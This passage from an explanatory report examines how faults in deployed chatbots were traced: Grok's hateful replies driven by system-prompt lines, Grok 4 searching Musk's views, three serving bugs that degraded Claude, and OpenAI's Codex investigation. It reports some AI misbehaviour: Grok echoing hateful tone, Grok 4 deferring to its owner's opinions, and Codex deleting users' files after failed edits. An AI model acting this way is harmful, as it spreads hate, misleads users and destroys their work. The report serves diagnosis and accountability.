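If either of two lines is enough to cause the fault, removing one changes nothing, and the tester may wrongly conclude that neither is a cause. If both are necessary, removing either one ends the fault, and each appears to be the whole cause. Testing combinations of lines would avoid these errors, but eleven lines have 2,048 combinations, and generating 280 replies for each would require more than half a million replies. In practice, testers try the combinations that look most suspicious.

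xAI named three lines. One told Grok to tell it like it is and not be afraid "to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply. The last told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engaging the user above its core values. They also made it reinforce whatever leanings users had already brought out in a thread, including hate speech.

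In the proposed feedback loop, a user writes something hateful, Grok matches the tone, as it was instructed to, and its reply becomes part of the thread it reads before replying again. Microsoft had suspected something similar in 2023, when it wrote that Bing's model reflected the tone of users' questions. Bing's model apparently did this without being instructed to.

After deleting the old instructions, xAI reran the threads that had set off the hostile replies and reported that the fault was gone. This is better evidence about a cause than OpenAI published for GPT-4o or the goblins, since xAI removed the suspected cause and checked the result. But xAI did not report any rates, how many threads or replies it had tested, or whether each of the three lines could cause the behavior alone.

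Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* notes that some of the replies contained Nazi references that nobody had prompted. These replies fit the loop poorly, because if the earlier posts in those threads were harmless, Grok had no hateful tone to match. The line about offending people might account for such replies, but the Nazism would still have had to come from the model itself.

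### Whether the model mattered

xAI wrote that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". If this means that nobody had changed the model that night, it is probably true. The fault began with an update to the code, ended when xAI removed the instructions and, according to the company, affected no other service that used its models. A change in the weights would probably have affected those services too.

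The phrase could also mean that Grok's training played no part, but an ablation of the prompt cannot establish that. Suppose the eleven lines raise the rate of hostile replies from 0 to 5 percent in Grok but only to 0.1 percent in a differently trained model. The fault then depends on both the lines and Grok's training, but testing Grok with and without the lines would show only the effect of the lines. Detecting the effect of training requires giving the same prompt to differently trained models, and xAI reports comparing only prompts.

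None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler, and a request to be blunt, human and engaging could produce many other personas. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* called the company's account a flimsy excuse. It noted that Musk had said he wanted to train Grok on "politically incorrect facts" and that xAI had released little information about its training data or methods. These are reasons to suspect the training, but they don't show what it contained.

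The American Prospect (2025) cites an experiment that makes it more plausible that training contributed to Grok's hostility. Researchers had trained a model to write insecure computer code, and it began to praise Hitler and tell users to kill themselves. Narrow training can thus make a model broadly hostile, an effect that researchers have since studied inside the models. But there is no evidence that xAI had trained Grok on comparable material. A researcher interviewed by Engadget considered training data a possible influence but said it was hard to be sure without knowing what the data contained. Engadget also noted that training data would not explain why Grok had changed so much after a single update.

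Musk gave both kinds of explanation. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler* quotes him as saying Grok was "too eager to please and be manipulated", which describes a disposition. He later blamed "a system prompt regression", which is a trigger. On July 13 he complained on X that the internet contained far more left-wing than right-wing nonsense, so he evidently thought that training text influenced models' output.

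xAI's new prompt provides a small clue. The Decoder reports that it still encouraged politically incorrect claims, provided that they were well supported by evidence. If that version did not bring the behavior back, then encouraging political incorrectness was not enough by itself. The cause could have been the exact wording of the old line or its combination with the instructions to match a post's tone and sound human.

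The New York Times came closest to an outside reproduction when its reporters measured Grok's political answers. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, they used xAI's historical system prompts and its API to recreate earlier versions of Grok, then gave each version 41 political questions from an opinion research center at the University of Chicago. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the finding that, by July 11, xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, particularly on government and the economy, and about a third to the left, mostly on social issues.

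If the reporters used the same model throughout, their results show that short instructions can shift a model's political answers considerably but cannot move every answer in the intended direction. Their test does not reproduce the events of July 8, because survey questions contain no hateful thread for the model to match. A closer test would add the eleven lines to the prompts of Grok and several other models, give them all the same threads and compare the rates of hostile replies. Outsiders could run this test because they have the text of the lines and can pay for access to the models, but they would have to reconstruct how the bot assembled a thread before passing it to the model.

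### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

xAI released a new model, Grok 4, in the same week, and users soon noticed that it sometimes looked up its owner's opinions before giving its own. The model displays some of its reasoning and its searches as it works. *New Grok AI model surprises experts by checking Elon Musk's views* describes a session in which a user asked it to choose a side in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. It searched X for Musk's posts on the subject, noted that his stance "could provide context, given his influence", and answered "Israel".

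The behavior varied between sessions. Willison and two others saw the same kind of search, but another user saw the model look up Grok's own reported positions instead and answer "Palestine".

Users could do part of the diagnosis because Grok displayed its searches and written reasoning. The answer "Israel" does not show how the model reached it, but a search limited to Musk's account is direct evidence of what the model consulted. The display is part of the model's output, closer to a log than to a view of its internals. The searches can be taken as a record of what happened, but the written reasoning may omit or misstate what influenced the answer.

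In mid-July xAI published an explanation, which Willison reproduced. According to xAI, when someone asked Grok 4 for its opinion, the model reasoned that an AI has none. Because it could identify xAI as its developer, it then searched for what the company or Musk had said, in order to align with them. xAI did not mention any instruction to consult Musk. This time the company described the model's disposition as well as the question that triggered it, but did not say how training had produced that disposition.

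xAI also described a fault that followed from the events of July 8. Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet, found the viral "MechaHitler" posts, and gave "MechaHitler" as its surname. Deleting the old instructions could not prevent this, because the earlier replies were online, where the new model could find them.

xAI responded to both problems by changing the prompt. One new line, which Willison identified in the published version, required answers to come from the model's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The line leaves the weights as they were, so a developer who runs Grok 4 with a different prompt may still see it search for Musk's views. The Decoder reports that xAI intended to correct the behavior in the model itself.

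## Serving faults in Claude, August and September 2025

Claude had three overlapping faults in its serving stack in the summer of 2025, and Anthropic took a month to begin repairing the first. An earlier serving fault in ChatGPT, in February 2024, was brief and obvious.

### The ChatGPT gibberish of February 2024

On February 20, 2024, ChatGPT began answering ordinary questions with nonsense. Slashdot's *ChatGPT Goes Temporarily 'Insane' With Unexpected Outputs, Spooking Users* quotes an Ars Technica report that many users complained on Reddit that the chatbot was "rambling" or "having a stroke". When one user asked what a computer was, the reply included the phrase "a web of art for the country, a mouse of science" (reproduced in Language Log's *ChatGPT having a stroke?*, 2024).

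OpenAI announced an investigation at 6:40 p.m. Eastern time, according to Gizmodo. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) shows that the company announced seven minutes later that it had identified the problem, so its engineers had probably started work before the first notice. OpenAI blamed an optimization that had introduced an error into the step where the system chooses tokens. The small programs that do the arithmetic had produced incorrect results on certain configurations of GPUs, the graphics chips that run many language models. OpenAI did not say how it had found the error or how many users had received gibberish.

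The fault was easy to detect because such replies were clearly not ordinary errors, but many of Claude's faulty answers in 2025 were harder to recognize.

### Three faults in one month

Users began reporting worse answers from Claude in early August 2025. Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August, after the complaints became more frequent and persistent, and found three separate faults.

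| Fault | Models affected | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | August 5 | Repair began September 4 and took until September 16 to 18 |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | August 25 | August 28 for the Opus models, September 2 for Sonnet 4 |
| Compiler fault in token selection | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3 and possibly Sonnet 4 | August 25 or 26 | September 4 for Haiku 3.5, September 12 for Opus 3 |

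The first fault was in the router. Anthropic was preparing some servers for a context window (the amount of text a model can consider at once) of one million tokens. From August 5, the router mistakenly sent short requests to these servers, affecting 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests among servers, unintentionally caused many more short requests to be misrouted. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Misrouting was much rarer for customers who reached Claude through other companies, peaking at 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock and staying below 0.0004 percent on Google's Vertex AI.

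About 30 percent of the Claude Code users who sent requests during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Misrouting a small share of requests could affect this many users because heavy users send many requests. If each request had an independent 0.8 percent chance of misrouting, a user would need to send only about 45 to have a 30 percent chance of at least one being misrouted. But the chances were not independent, because Anthropic's routing was what it describes as "sticky", meaning later messages in an exchange usually went to the same server as the first. One programmer could therefore get poor answers for a whole session while a colleague noticed nothing.

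Anthropic did not explain why the long-context servers gave worse answers to short requests. Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, guessed that those servers ran a version of the model with different training, which would mean that affected users were in effect talking to another model. Nothing Anthropic published confirms his guess.

The second fault put Thai and Chinese characters into English answers and obvious syntax errors into code. On August 25, Anthropic installed a faulty configuration on the servers that run Claude on TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips. A performance optimization then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never have appeared.

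Anthropic first noticed this fault in its most capable model, Opus 4.1. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes a notice in which Anthropic attributed 56.5 hours of worse answers from Opus 4.1 to an update of its serving software. The dates it gave for the worse answers match those of the corrupted output. IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025) dates the notice to August 29. By August 29, Anthropic had returned Opus 4.1 to the earlier software, but it left the faulty configuration in place for Sonnet 4 until September 2. Anthropic has not explained those five days, though perhaps its engineers did not yet know which part of the update had caused the fault.

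Willison found the notice remarkable because complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded. He added that Anthropic had said it does not change a released model's weights without changing the version number. That may have been true throughout August, but it did not protect users from faults in the software around the model.

### How the most likely token disappeared

The third fault was in the code that selects each token after the model has computed its scores. The cutoff that Anthropic applies to unlikely tokens is called top-p sampling, which Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, introduced as "nucleus sampling". They found that drawing tokens from the whole vocabulary often produces incoherent text. Tens of thousands of tokens are each very unlikely, but together they have a considerable chance of selection. Top-p sampling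 keeps the smallest set, *V*, whose probabilities reach the threshold *p*, and rescales them so that they add up to one:

$$P'(x) = \frac{P(x)}{\sum_{y \in V} P(y)}$$

Suppose a model is continuing the sentence "The capital of France is", only four tokens are possible, and the threshold is 0.99. The first three tokens have a combined probability of 0.995, so the software discards the fourth.

| Next token | Model's probability | Correct top-p sampling | With the most likely token missing |
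|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.900 | 0.905 | 0 |
| the | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.70 |
| located | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| Lyon | 0.005 | 0 | 0.05 |

If the software loses "Paris", the other three tokens share a probability of only 0.1, and rescaling multiplies each one's probability by ten. Reaching the threshold now takes all three, so "Lyon" is no longer excluded and has a 1 in 20 chance of being selected. Losing a token does the most damage when the model gives it nearly all the probability, as it often does for a fact or the next symbol in a line of code, and hardly matters when several other tokens are about as good.

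To apply top-p sampling, the software has to know which tokens are most likely. Anthropic divides its models among tens of chips or more, so a complete sort of the vocabulary would require a lot of communication between chips. Anthropic instead used a shortcut called approximate top-k. Exact top-k returns the *k* tokens with the highest probabilities, and the approximate version returns most of them in less time.

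The shortcut comes from *TPU-KNN* (2022), which developed it for finding similar items in large databases. As *Faster Approximate Top-K* (2025) explains, the operation divides the values into buckets, keeps the highest value in each bucket and sorts those that remain. A token is therefore lost only if a more likely token is in the same bucket. If there are *L* buckets and tokens fall into them at random, the token ranked *j* survives with probability

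$$\left(1-\frac{1}{L}\right)^{j-1}$$

With 1,000 buckets, the hundredth most likely token is kept about 91 percent of the time and the second most likely 99.9 percent. On average the operation finds about 95 percent of the top 100, which is also the default target in JAX, a programming library for such chips. The most likely token (*j* = 1) is always kept because no other token can displace it, so the approximation should never have lost "Paris".

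### A workaround that hid a deeper fault

Anthropic's engineers had already discovered in December 2024 that their TPU code occasionally dropped the most likely token when the temperature was zero, the setting at which the software should always choose that token. They added a workaround for that case and found the cause months later.

The model computes probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the relevant part of a TPU is built for 32-bit numbers. Google's XLA compiler converts some operations to 32 bits to save time. Two steps in the code could then get different results for which token was most likely. In the 16-bit format Anthropic uses, for example, numbers between 0.25 and 0.5 are multiples of 1/512, so a probability of 0.4012 is rounded to 0.4004. If one step found a highest probability of 0.4012 in 32 bits and the next searched for a 16-bit number at least that large, it would miss the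 most likely token. Anthropic's code was more complicated, but a mismatch of this kind caused it to drop the most likely token.

On August 11, 2025, the engineers added to their code a short program that reproduced the disagreement and showed that a compiler setting caused it by design. Two weeks later they released a rewrite of the token-selection code that corrected the precision. They also removed the December workaround because they believed they had fixed the root cause.

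Removing the workaround exposed a separate fault in approximate top-k, which the workaround had been hiding by accident. For certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together), the compiled operation sometimes returned completely wrong results, which could exclude the most likely token. Developers who remove a workaround usually check that the old symptom has not returned. That check could miss this fault, because the rewrite had fixed the old symptom at temperature zero and this one appeared only under particular conditions.

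The approximate top-k bug behaved differently depending on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether the engineers had turned on their debugging tools. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The engineers eventually wrote a small program that produced wrong results on a TPU and correct ones on an ordinary processor, and sent it to the Google engineers responsible for the compiler. They also found that exact top-k was no longer as slow as it used to be, so they switched to it, and they moved some other operations to 32-bit precision.

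*DiFR* attributes the Thai and Chinese characters to the missing tokens, but Anthropic describes these as two faults with different causes. A test that searched for those characters would therefore probably have missed many of the answers that lost their most likely token.

### Why the evaluations missed the faults

Anthropic tests changes to its servers with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Its engineers also check some answers by hand and release each change to a small group of users first. These checks did not reveal the faults in time, and the company acknowledges that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

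The faults were hard to detect partly because averaging over all requests dilutes a fault's effect. If a fault affects a share *f* of all requests and lowers their success rate by *d* points, the overall success rate falls by only *f* × *d* points. Anthropic did not publish how much worse the affected answers were, so the table below assumes that their success rate drops from 60 to 50 percent. It uses the sample-size formula from the discussion of GPT-4, with the same 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power.

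| Share of requests affected | Fall in the average score | Test runs needed before and after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 points | about 380 each |
| 16% | 1.6 points | about 14,800 each |
| 0.8% | 0.08 points | about 5.9 million each |

A fault that affects one request in 125 therefore takes 15,625 times as many runs to detect as one that affects every request. Even when the misrouting was at its worst, detecting it would have required thousands of runs within the hour. Sticky routing could have made detection harder, because a test that sent all its questions in one session would probably have reached only one server and revealed very little about the others.

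Based on the table, a better test would have been to send 380 questions to the long-context servers and 380 to the usual ones, which could have reliably detected a ten-point difference. But Anthropic's engineers would have had to think of dividing the results by type of server. OpenAI found the source of the goblins in a similar way, by splitting its traffic by personality.

Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, Anthropic notes, and this hid some of the damage. In the sentence about France, if the software loses "Paris" and selects "the", the model can continue with "city of Paris". If it selects "located", the model can go on to describe where Paris is. Only "Lyon" leads directly to a wrong answer, so Claude would usually pass a test that scored the final answer. But a long programming session has many more places where a lost token can do harm, and a single syntax error may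 stop the program from running.

Anthropic's limits on reading users' conversations also hindered its engineers. But even with the text of a conversation, an engineer might not have been able to reproduce the compiler fault, because it depended on the batch size and on other operations on the server, neither of which is recorded in a saved conversation.

The faults overlapped in time, which made every clue harder to interpret. In the last days of August, a Sonnet 4 user might have had a misrouted request, corrupted output or possibly a lost token. The symptoms differed, and their frequency varied by platform. If engineers undid one change, the rollback would seem to have failed because the other faults would still cause complaints. Complaints rose sharply on August 29, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's change to load balancing, which seemed routine.

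### Whether ordinary software tests would have worked

Some engineers thought Anthropic had drawn the wrong lesson. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who was struck by an apparent lack of unit tests, which are automatic checks of individual pieces of code. He noted that the program Anthropic published for the compiler fault printed its results but did not check them. He also objected that the company's remedies relied even more on evaluations.

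He has a good case about the router, because a test can give it a short request and check which type of server it selects without running a language model. The case is less clear for the compiler fault. A unit test could supply lists of random numbers and check that the highest is always kept, but the fault appeared only for some batch sizes and changed with the surrounding code, so an isolated test might have passed. To have a good chance of catching it, Anthropic would have had to test the same compiled code that ran on the servers, with many batch sizes.

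Faults that do not cause a crash are common in inference engines. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) summarizes a study by Liu and colleagues of 929 bugs in five engines. More than 35 percent of the bugs led to wrong outputs, hangs or other problems without a crash. The paper also cites an analysis of two widely used programs in which the existing tests had missed most bugs, often because the test cases were inadequate.

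Anthropic runs Claude on three families of chips, which multiplies the configurations it has to check. Philipp Schmid, an engineer at Google DeepMind, wondered in a comment quoted by InfoQ whether that flexibility was worth the slower development and the harm to customers. Using several kinds of chips did limit the damage in this case, however, because the faults on TPUs did not affect Claude on Amazon's and Google's cloud services.

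### What user reports contributed

Users detected the decline, and their detailed reports later helped Anthropic "identify and isolate" the faults, according to its series of status notices, *Model output quality* (2025). The most useful reports described a specific change or gave examples of strange behavior, and reports from different kinds of use revealed patterns.

Anthropic first observed the compiler fault in Haiku 3.5 and undid the change for that model on September 4. It then noticed that users' complaints about Opus 3 fitted the same fault, and undid the change there on September 12. Without those complaints, the fault might have lasted longer in Opus 3, which Anthropic was not examining. Anthropic could not reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4 but undid the change there too as a precaution.

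The evidence for the three explanations is uneven. Anthropic published a small program that reproduces the compiler fault, which is strong evidence that the fault existed. It reports that it identified the cause of the corrupted output and reversed the change. It gives detailed counts of the misrouting, presumably from its routing logs, but does not describe how its engineers came to suspect the router. It published no before-and-after scores for any of the repairs.

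Anthropic's status notices show that it took time to understand the faults. On September 9, it announced that it had found and resolved two faults, one of them the misrouting. According to its September 17 account, the fix for the misrouting did not reach all of its own platform until September 16. The notice listed Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 under a single second fault, but the later account treats the corrupted output and the compiler fault as separate problems.

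Some complaints remain unexplained. In *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), published on September 9, a blogger reported that Opus 4.1 had lost track of a 7,000-word document after 2,000 words. In its notice that day, Anthropic said it was still investigating reports about Opus 4.1, but its final account lists no fault in the model after August 28. The blogger may have encountered the August fault, a fault that Anthropic never found, or an ordinary weakness of the model.

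The blogger also suspected that Anthropic had deliberately lowered quality to reduce the load on its servers, because new usage limits took effect on August 28. Anthropic denied this. The timing is weak evidence, since the first fault began three weeks earlier. The compiler fault also has a specific technical cause that does not look like a way to save money. Outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's word that the misrouting was not deliberate.

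### The promised changes

Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters to the checks it makes before releasing a change. Such a test can detect a fault that would barely change a benchmark score. Suppose that Thai characters normally appear in one English answer in 100,000 and that a fault raises this to one in 1,000. Among 10,000 answers, a tester would expect 0.1 such cases without the fault and ten with it. But the test only finds faults that produce the characters it checks for.

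Along with the continuous checks on production systems, the company announced evaluations that distinguish more reliably between working and broken versions of its software, and promised better tools for investigating users' reports without weakening their privacy. It gave no measurements of how well the new evaluations work. The evaluations were designed for faults on the servers, but the faults that weakened Claude Code in the spring of 2026 came from changes to the product.

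### What the model's internals could have revealed

Anthropic's account does not mention anyone examining what the model had learned. There was little reason to begin there, because faults outside the weights can leave the activations normal. Interpretability researchers look for representations, which are patterns in a model's activations that correspond to something meaningful, such as a city or a tone of voice. In the example above, they might find that the model represented Paris as the answer just before the software selected "Lyon". But a log of the model's scores and the selected token would show the mismatch without any need to interpret the activations.

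For the misrouted requests, a record of which server handled each one is also more direct evidence than the activations. Activations on a long-context server might differ from those on a regular one, but a researcher who found the difference would still have to learn that the request had been sent to the wrong server. The corrupted output is harder to classify because Anthropic did not say exactly where the wrong probabilities arose. If the error occurred while the model was computing its scores, some activations would have been wrong too.

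According to *DiFR*, which has one author from Anthropic, checks on a model's internals also "fundamentally cannot verify the sampling process itself". In such a check, a verifier runs a finished answer through a trusted copy of the model and compares the activations with those the server recorded. The activations depend on the text so far, not on how the software chose it. If a faulty sampler picks "Lyon", the trusted copy will also process "Lyon", and the two sets of activations will match.

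The paper's main method checks the tokens instead. Many inference engines select a token by adding a random number to each token's score and taking the highest total. If the verifier knows the seed that produced the random numbers, it can calculate which token the server should have selected. Correct systems agree on more than 98 percent of tokens, and most disagreements occur when rounding changes which of two nearly tied tokens is selected. If a fault dropped the most likely token, the check would usually reveal it, because the total for the token that should have been selected would be far above the total for the one that was.

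The researchers simulated a related fault in which, for 1 percent of tokens, the software picked at random from the model's top 2 choices or, in another version, its top 32, ignoring their scores. With a small Llama model, the method detected both versions from a modest number of tokens. With a larger Qwen model and mixed hardware, the average score did not reveal the top-2 version, and the researchers had to give more weight to rare, large disagreements. Anthropic could apply a method like this to its own servers because it has the weights and controls the random numbers.

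Comparing activations is more useful when the arithmetic inside the model is wrong. *EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 70 resolved faults of this general kind in two popular open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang. It attributed 19.4 percent of them to numerical precision alone. In about half of the cases, developers had compared the faulty program with another one. One fault produced no error message but lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 on a benchmark by nearly 30 percent, and developers spent months pursuing wrong explanations.

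Gu and colleagues automated the comparison. Their system matches the parts of the model in the suspect program with those in a trusted one, runs the same prompts through both and calculates an error ratio for each part:

$$R = \frac{\lVert X_T - Y_R \rVert}{\lVert X_R - Y_R \rVert}$$

*X_T* is the suspect program's output, *X_R* is the trusted program's output at the same low precision, and *Y_R* is the trusted program's output at full precision. The denominator measures ordinary rounding error, so a correct part should have a ratio near 1. Faulty parts in the tests had ratios from about 3 to more than 1,000. The system looks for the first part after which the ratio stays high. On 17 known faults, its three candidates included the faulty part in 80 percent of first attempts, and each case cost about $30.

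This method checks whether two programs compute the same values inside a model, without interpreting what those values represent. It might have located the source of Claude's corrupted output if the arithmetic was at fault. Gu and colleagues consider it less suitable for errors in how a system coordinates requests, which would include Claude's misrouting.

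## The search for a fault in Codex, October 2025

Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, reads a programmer's files, edits them and runs commands until it finishes a task. OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex on September 15, 2025. *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (OpenAI, 2025) describes it as a version of GPT-5 adapted to this work. Over the following weeks, more and more users complained that Codex had got worse.

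OpenAI saw no immediate sign of a decline in its employees' own use of Codex or in its overall metrics for the product. It nevertheless assigned some of its best engineers to investigate full time. On October 31, Tibo (2025) reported in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the Codex team had found several small faults but no large one that would explain a steady decline.

### How the team narrowed the search

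OpenAI announced its plan a week before the report and released a better feedback command the next day. Users could mark a conversation as a good result, a bad result or a bug and describe it in their own words. Engineers could trace the conversation through OpenAI's systems to the exact hardware that had run the model. They were soon sorting through more than 100 user reports a day.

By linking complaints to hardware, the engineers could compare complaint rates between groups of servers, much as OpenAI later compared goblin mentions between personalities. Users do not know which servers they are on, so their expectations cannot explain a difference in complaint rates.

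The company also moved all its employees to the setup that the public used. Some had evidently been using a different one, so their good experiences had been weak evidence that the public product was working properly.

The engineers then removed more than 60 feature flags, switches that turn a piece of code on or off for some users without a new release, and began removing 80 more. Because of such flags, two users with the same version of Codex may be running different software. If 60 flags can be set independently, there are more than a billion billion combinations. Removing flags simplifies the search by making users' software more alike. But if one of the flags had caused a fault, removing many at once could have ended the fault without revealing which flag caused it.

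A separate group spent the working week proposing causes and testing them one by one. The engineers used Codex to help run evaluations and analyze data.

### Retention as a clue to faulty servers

One of the team's methods does not appear in the published accounts of the earlier incidents. The engineers trained statistical models to relate hourly user retention, a measure of whether users keep coming back, to the features of their requests. These included the model, the version of Codex, the operating system, the time of day, the group of servers, the hardware and the user's subscription. OpenAI does not define the retention measure precisely or name the type of model. A simple choice would be logistic regression:

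$$\log\frac{r}{1-r} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 h + \beta_2 t + \dots$$

Here *r* is the probability that a user returns, *h* is 1 for older hardware and 0 for newer, and *t* is 1 at night and 0 during the day. Each of the other features has its own term. The analyst estimates *β*₁, which measures how older hardware is related to retention among requests that are otherwise alike.

An invented example shows why the other terms are necessary.

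| | Newer hardware | Older hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Daytime users who return | 80% of 9,000 | 80% of 1,000 |
| Nighttime users who return | 60% of 1,000 | 60% of 1,000 |
| All users who return | 78% | 70% |

Users on older hardware are less likely to return because more of them work at night, when fewer people return on any hardware. A model that includes the time of day would correctly estimate that the hardware has no effect on whether users return.

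Retention data cover every user, and using them doesn't require anyone to read conversations or judge answers. They are most informative about features that users do not choose. If the router assigns hardware almost at random, comparing retention between types of hardware is close to an experiment. People who pay for an expensive subscription differ from those who do not, so a difference in retention between these two groups may have nothing to do with quality.

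But users also leave because of prices, usage limits or a competitor's new product, and they may return to a product that is bad for them. The flattering April 2025 version of GPT-4o, for example, had an especially high rate of daily return visits. Retention can therefore suggest a possible cause to investigate, but it cannot show that answers have become worse.

The team checked its suspicions by running evaluations on each type of hardware. Some of the older hardware gave slightly worse results, and the retention analysis lent this finding some support, so OpenAI stopped using that hardware. The company published no scores and did not say how much of its traffic the older hardware had handled.

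### The faults OpenAI found

The findings came from several layers of the product.

| Finding | Where it arose | Size that OpenAI reported | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse results on some older hardware | Serving stack | "Slight" | Removed the hardware |
| Lower accuracy after repeated compaction | Harness | Grew with each compaction; no scores | Changed the summaries and added a warning |
| Answers that switched language | Token selection | Less than 0.25% of sessions | Prepared a corrected version |
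| Files deleted and re-created after failed edits | Model's behavior | Some reports | Planned limits on risky edits and better training |
| Slow commands retried with longer time limits | Model's behavior | A few example sessions | Planned better training |
| Slow authentication | Back-end systems | Up to about 50 milliseconds per request | Began a repair |

Compaction lets a session continue when the model's context window is nearly full. Codex has the model summarize the conversation, clears the context and starts again with the summary as the first message. The summary is then the model's only record of the earlier work. In a long session, later summaries are based on text that includes earlier ones, and details are lost each time. For example, if each compaction preserved 90 percent of the details that matter, 73 percent would remain after three.

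OpenAI's evaluations confirmed that performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose. The team also found that a growing share of sessions used compaction, though the number of tokens per session had stayed fairly steady. This may be because more users had installed a version that compacts automatically. According to its *Changelog*, OpenAI released this feature on September 15, the same day as GPT-5-Codex. The timing of the complaints therefore cannot show whether users were reacting to the new model or to compaction.

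Without compaction, users would have had to start a new session and lose the context entirely, so it did not necessarily make Codex worse than before. But someone who kept working in one long session could see the answers deteriorate even if new sessions were as good as ever. OpenAI changed the software to avoid summaries of summaries and added a warning to keep conversations shorter.

The language fault came from constrained sampling, in which the software limits the tokens the model may choose so that its output follows a required format. A bug in the code produced sequences of tokens unlike those the model had learned from, and the model sometimes changed languages mid-answer. In Tibo's example, an English explanation of some code switches to Korean. The Korean sentence gives sensible advice about the same code, so the model was still working on the task. The symptom alone does not identify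 the cause, because a different serving fault made Claude insert Thai characters in August 2025, and training data caused wrong-language answers in other models.

The file deletions came from the model's behavior. When Codex failed to apply an edit, the model sometimes deleted the whole file and rewrote it. This works if both steps succeed, but an interruption between them can leave the user without the file. The changelog lists a November 6 update to GPT-5-Codex with more reliable edits and fewer destructive actions, but gives no error rates.

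### What OpenAI ruled out

The team ran evaluations on every version of the Codex command-line program from 0.40 onward and found no decline. Version 0.45 performed as well as earlier ones on several evaluations while using about 10 percent fewer tokens. In other evaluations, the team found no problems with two months of changes to the prompt and the option to search the web. It also found no increase in errors about which folder Codex was working in. Users had complained that tasks took longer, but OpenAI's measurements showed that response times had improved overall.

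The engineers also examined the Responses API, the software that passes requests from Codex to the model. They reviewed more than 100 code changes and compared the input tokens the model received from versions of the API from several months. The only difference they reported was two extra line breaks around the description of the model's tools, and further analysis suggested these had no effect on performance. OpenAI does not mention anyone examining the model's activations.

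It is hard to know how much these negative results rule out, because OpenAI did not publish the number of test runs or the smallest decline its evaluations could have detected. Reliably detecting a three-point drop on coding tasks can take thousands of runs per version, as calculated above.

OpenAI also does not report a comparison between GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5, although complaints increased around the launch of GPT-5-Codex. The retention analysis included the choice of model, but OpenAI gives no result for that factor. GPT-5-Codex may have been better on average but worse at some tasks that mattered to the people who complained.

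### The missing environment variables

In January 2026, an outside developer reported a fault that had been in Codex throughout the investigation. Fitch's *Ghost in the Codex Machine* traces it to a security measure that OpenAI had switched on for public versions of the command-line program. OpenAI had originally made the measure optional, in a code change titled *add support for CODEX_SECURE_MODE=1*.

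The measure removed certain environment variables, which are settings that a program passes to programs it starts. Two of them, `LD_LIBRARY_PATH` on Linux and `DYLD_LIBRARY_PATH` on Macs, specify where to look for shared libraries of code. An attacker can misuse them to make a program load malicious code. But many programs need them, for instance to find fast mathematical routines or the software that runs calculations on a graphics chip. When Codex started such a program, the program could fail to find the fast library and use a much slower one without producing an error message.

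Fitch's basic test showed that the variables were present when he printed them in an ordinary terminal but missing when he printed them in a command that Codex ran. He also timed a calculation that took about 2.71 seconds with the fault, 11.3 times as long as the 0.239 seconds it took without it. He dates his report on GitHub, where OpenAI publishes the code, to January 8 and the correction to January 9.

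OpenAI confirmed the main part of this account. In the note accompanying its fix, it cited Fitch's report and an earlier one, and accepted that the missing variables could cause significant performance problems. It said it had introduced the measure as a precaution, not in response to a known security issue. In the release notes for version 0.80.0, OpenAI mentioned slowdowns of more than tenfold, especially in programs that use graphics chips, and thanked Fitch for his investigation. The tenfold figure comes from his report, so it is not an independent measurement.

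OpenAI's documents do not confirm Fitch's larger claims. He writes that some work on graphics chips slowed by a factor of 100 to 300, and he links the fault to complaints that Codex felt slow. Another version of his page adds that OpenAI's specialists investigated for weeks and "walked away without a root cause". But OpenAI described a single week of concentrated work, and it had found causes for several smaller problems. Fitch also calls the fault the main obstacle to Codex's use of subagents, additional agents that handle parts of a task. Neither the fix nor the release notes mention this. He writes that he "shipped" the fix, but the release notes list another programmer as the author of the code change.

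The fault also came too late to have caused the first complaints. Fitch dates the code change to September 30 and says version 0.43.0, released the next day, was the first affected, but OpenAI's release notes list the change under the next version, 0.44.0. Either way, the fault began about two weeks after the launch of GPT-5-Codex. It slowed programs on users' own computers and did not alter the model. It affected only people whose software relied on the missing variables, and neither Fitch nor OpenAI says how many there were.

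OpenAI's investigation could easily have missed this fault. According to Fitch, the code that removed the variables ran before Codex started logging and gave no warning. Development builds skipped that code, so an engineer testing one would have seen normal behavior. OpenAI's evaluations covered versions from before and after the change, but they could reveal the fault only if a test program needed those variables. Measurements of OpenAI's servers would not have shown a slow calculation on a customer's computer.

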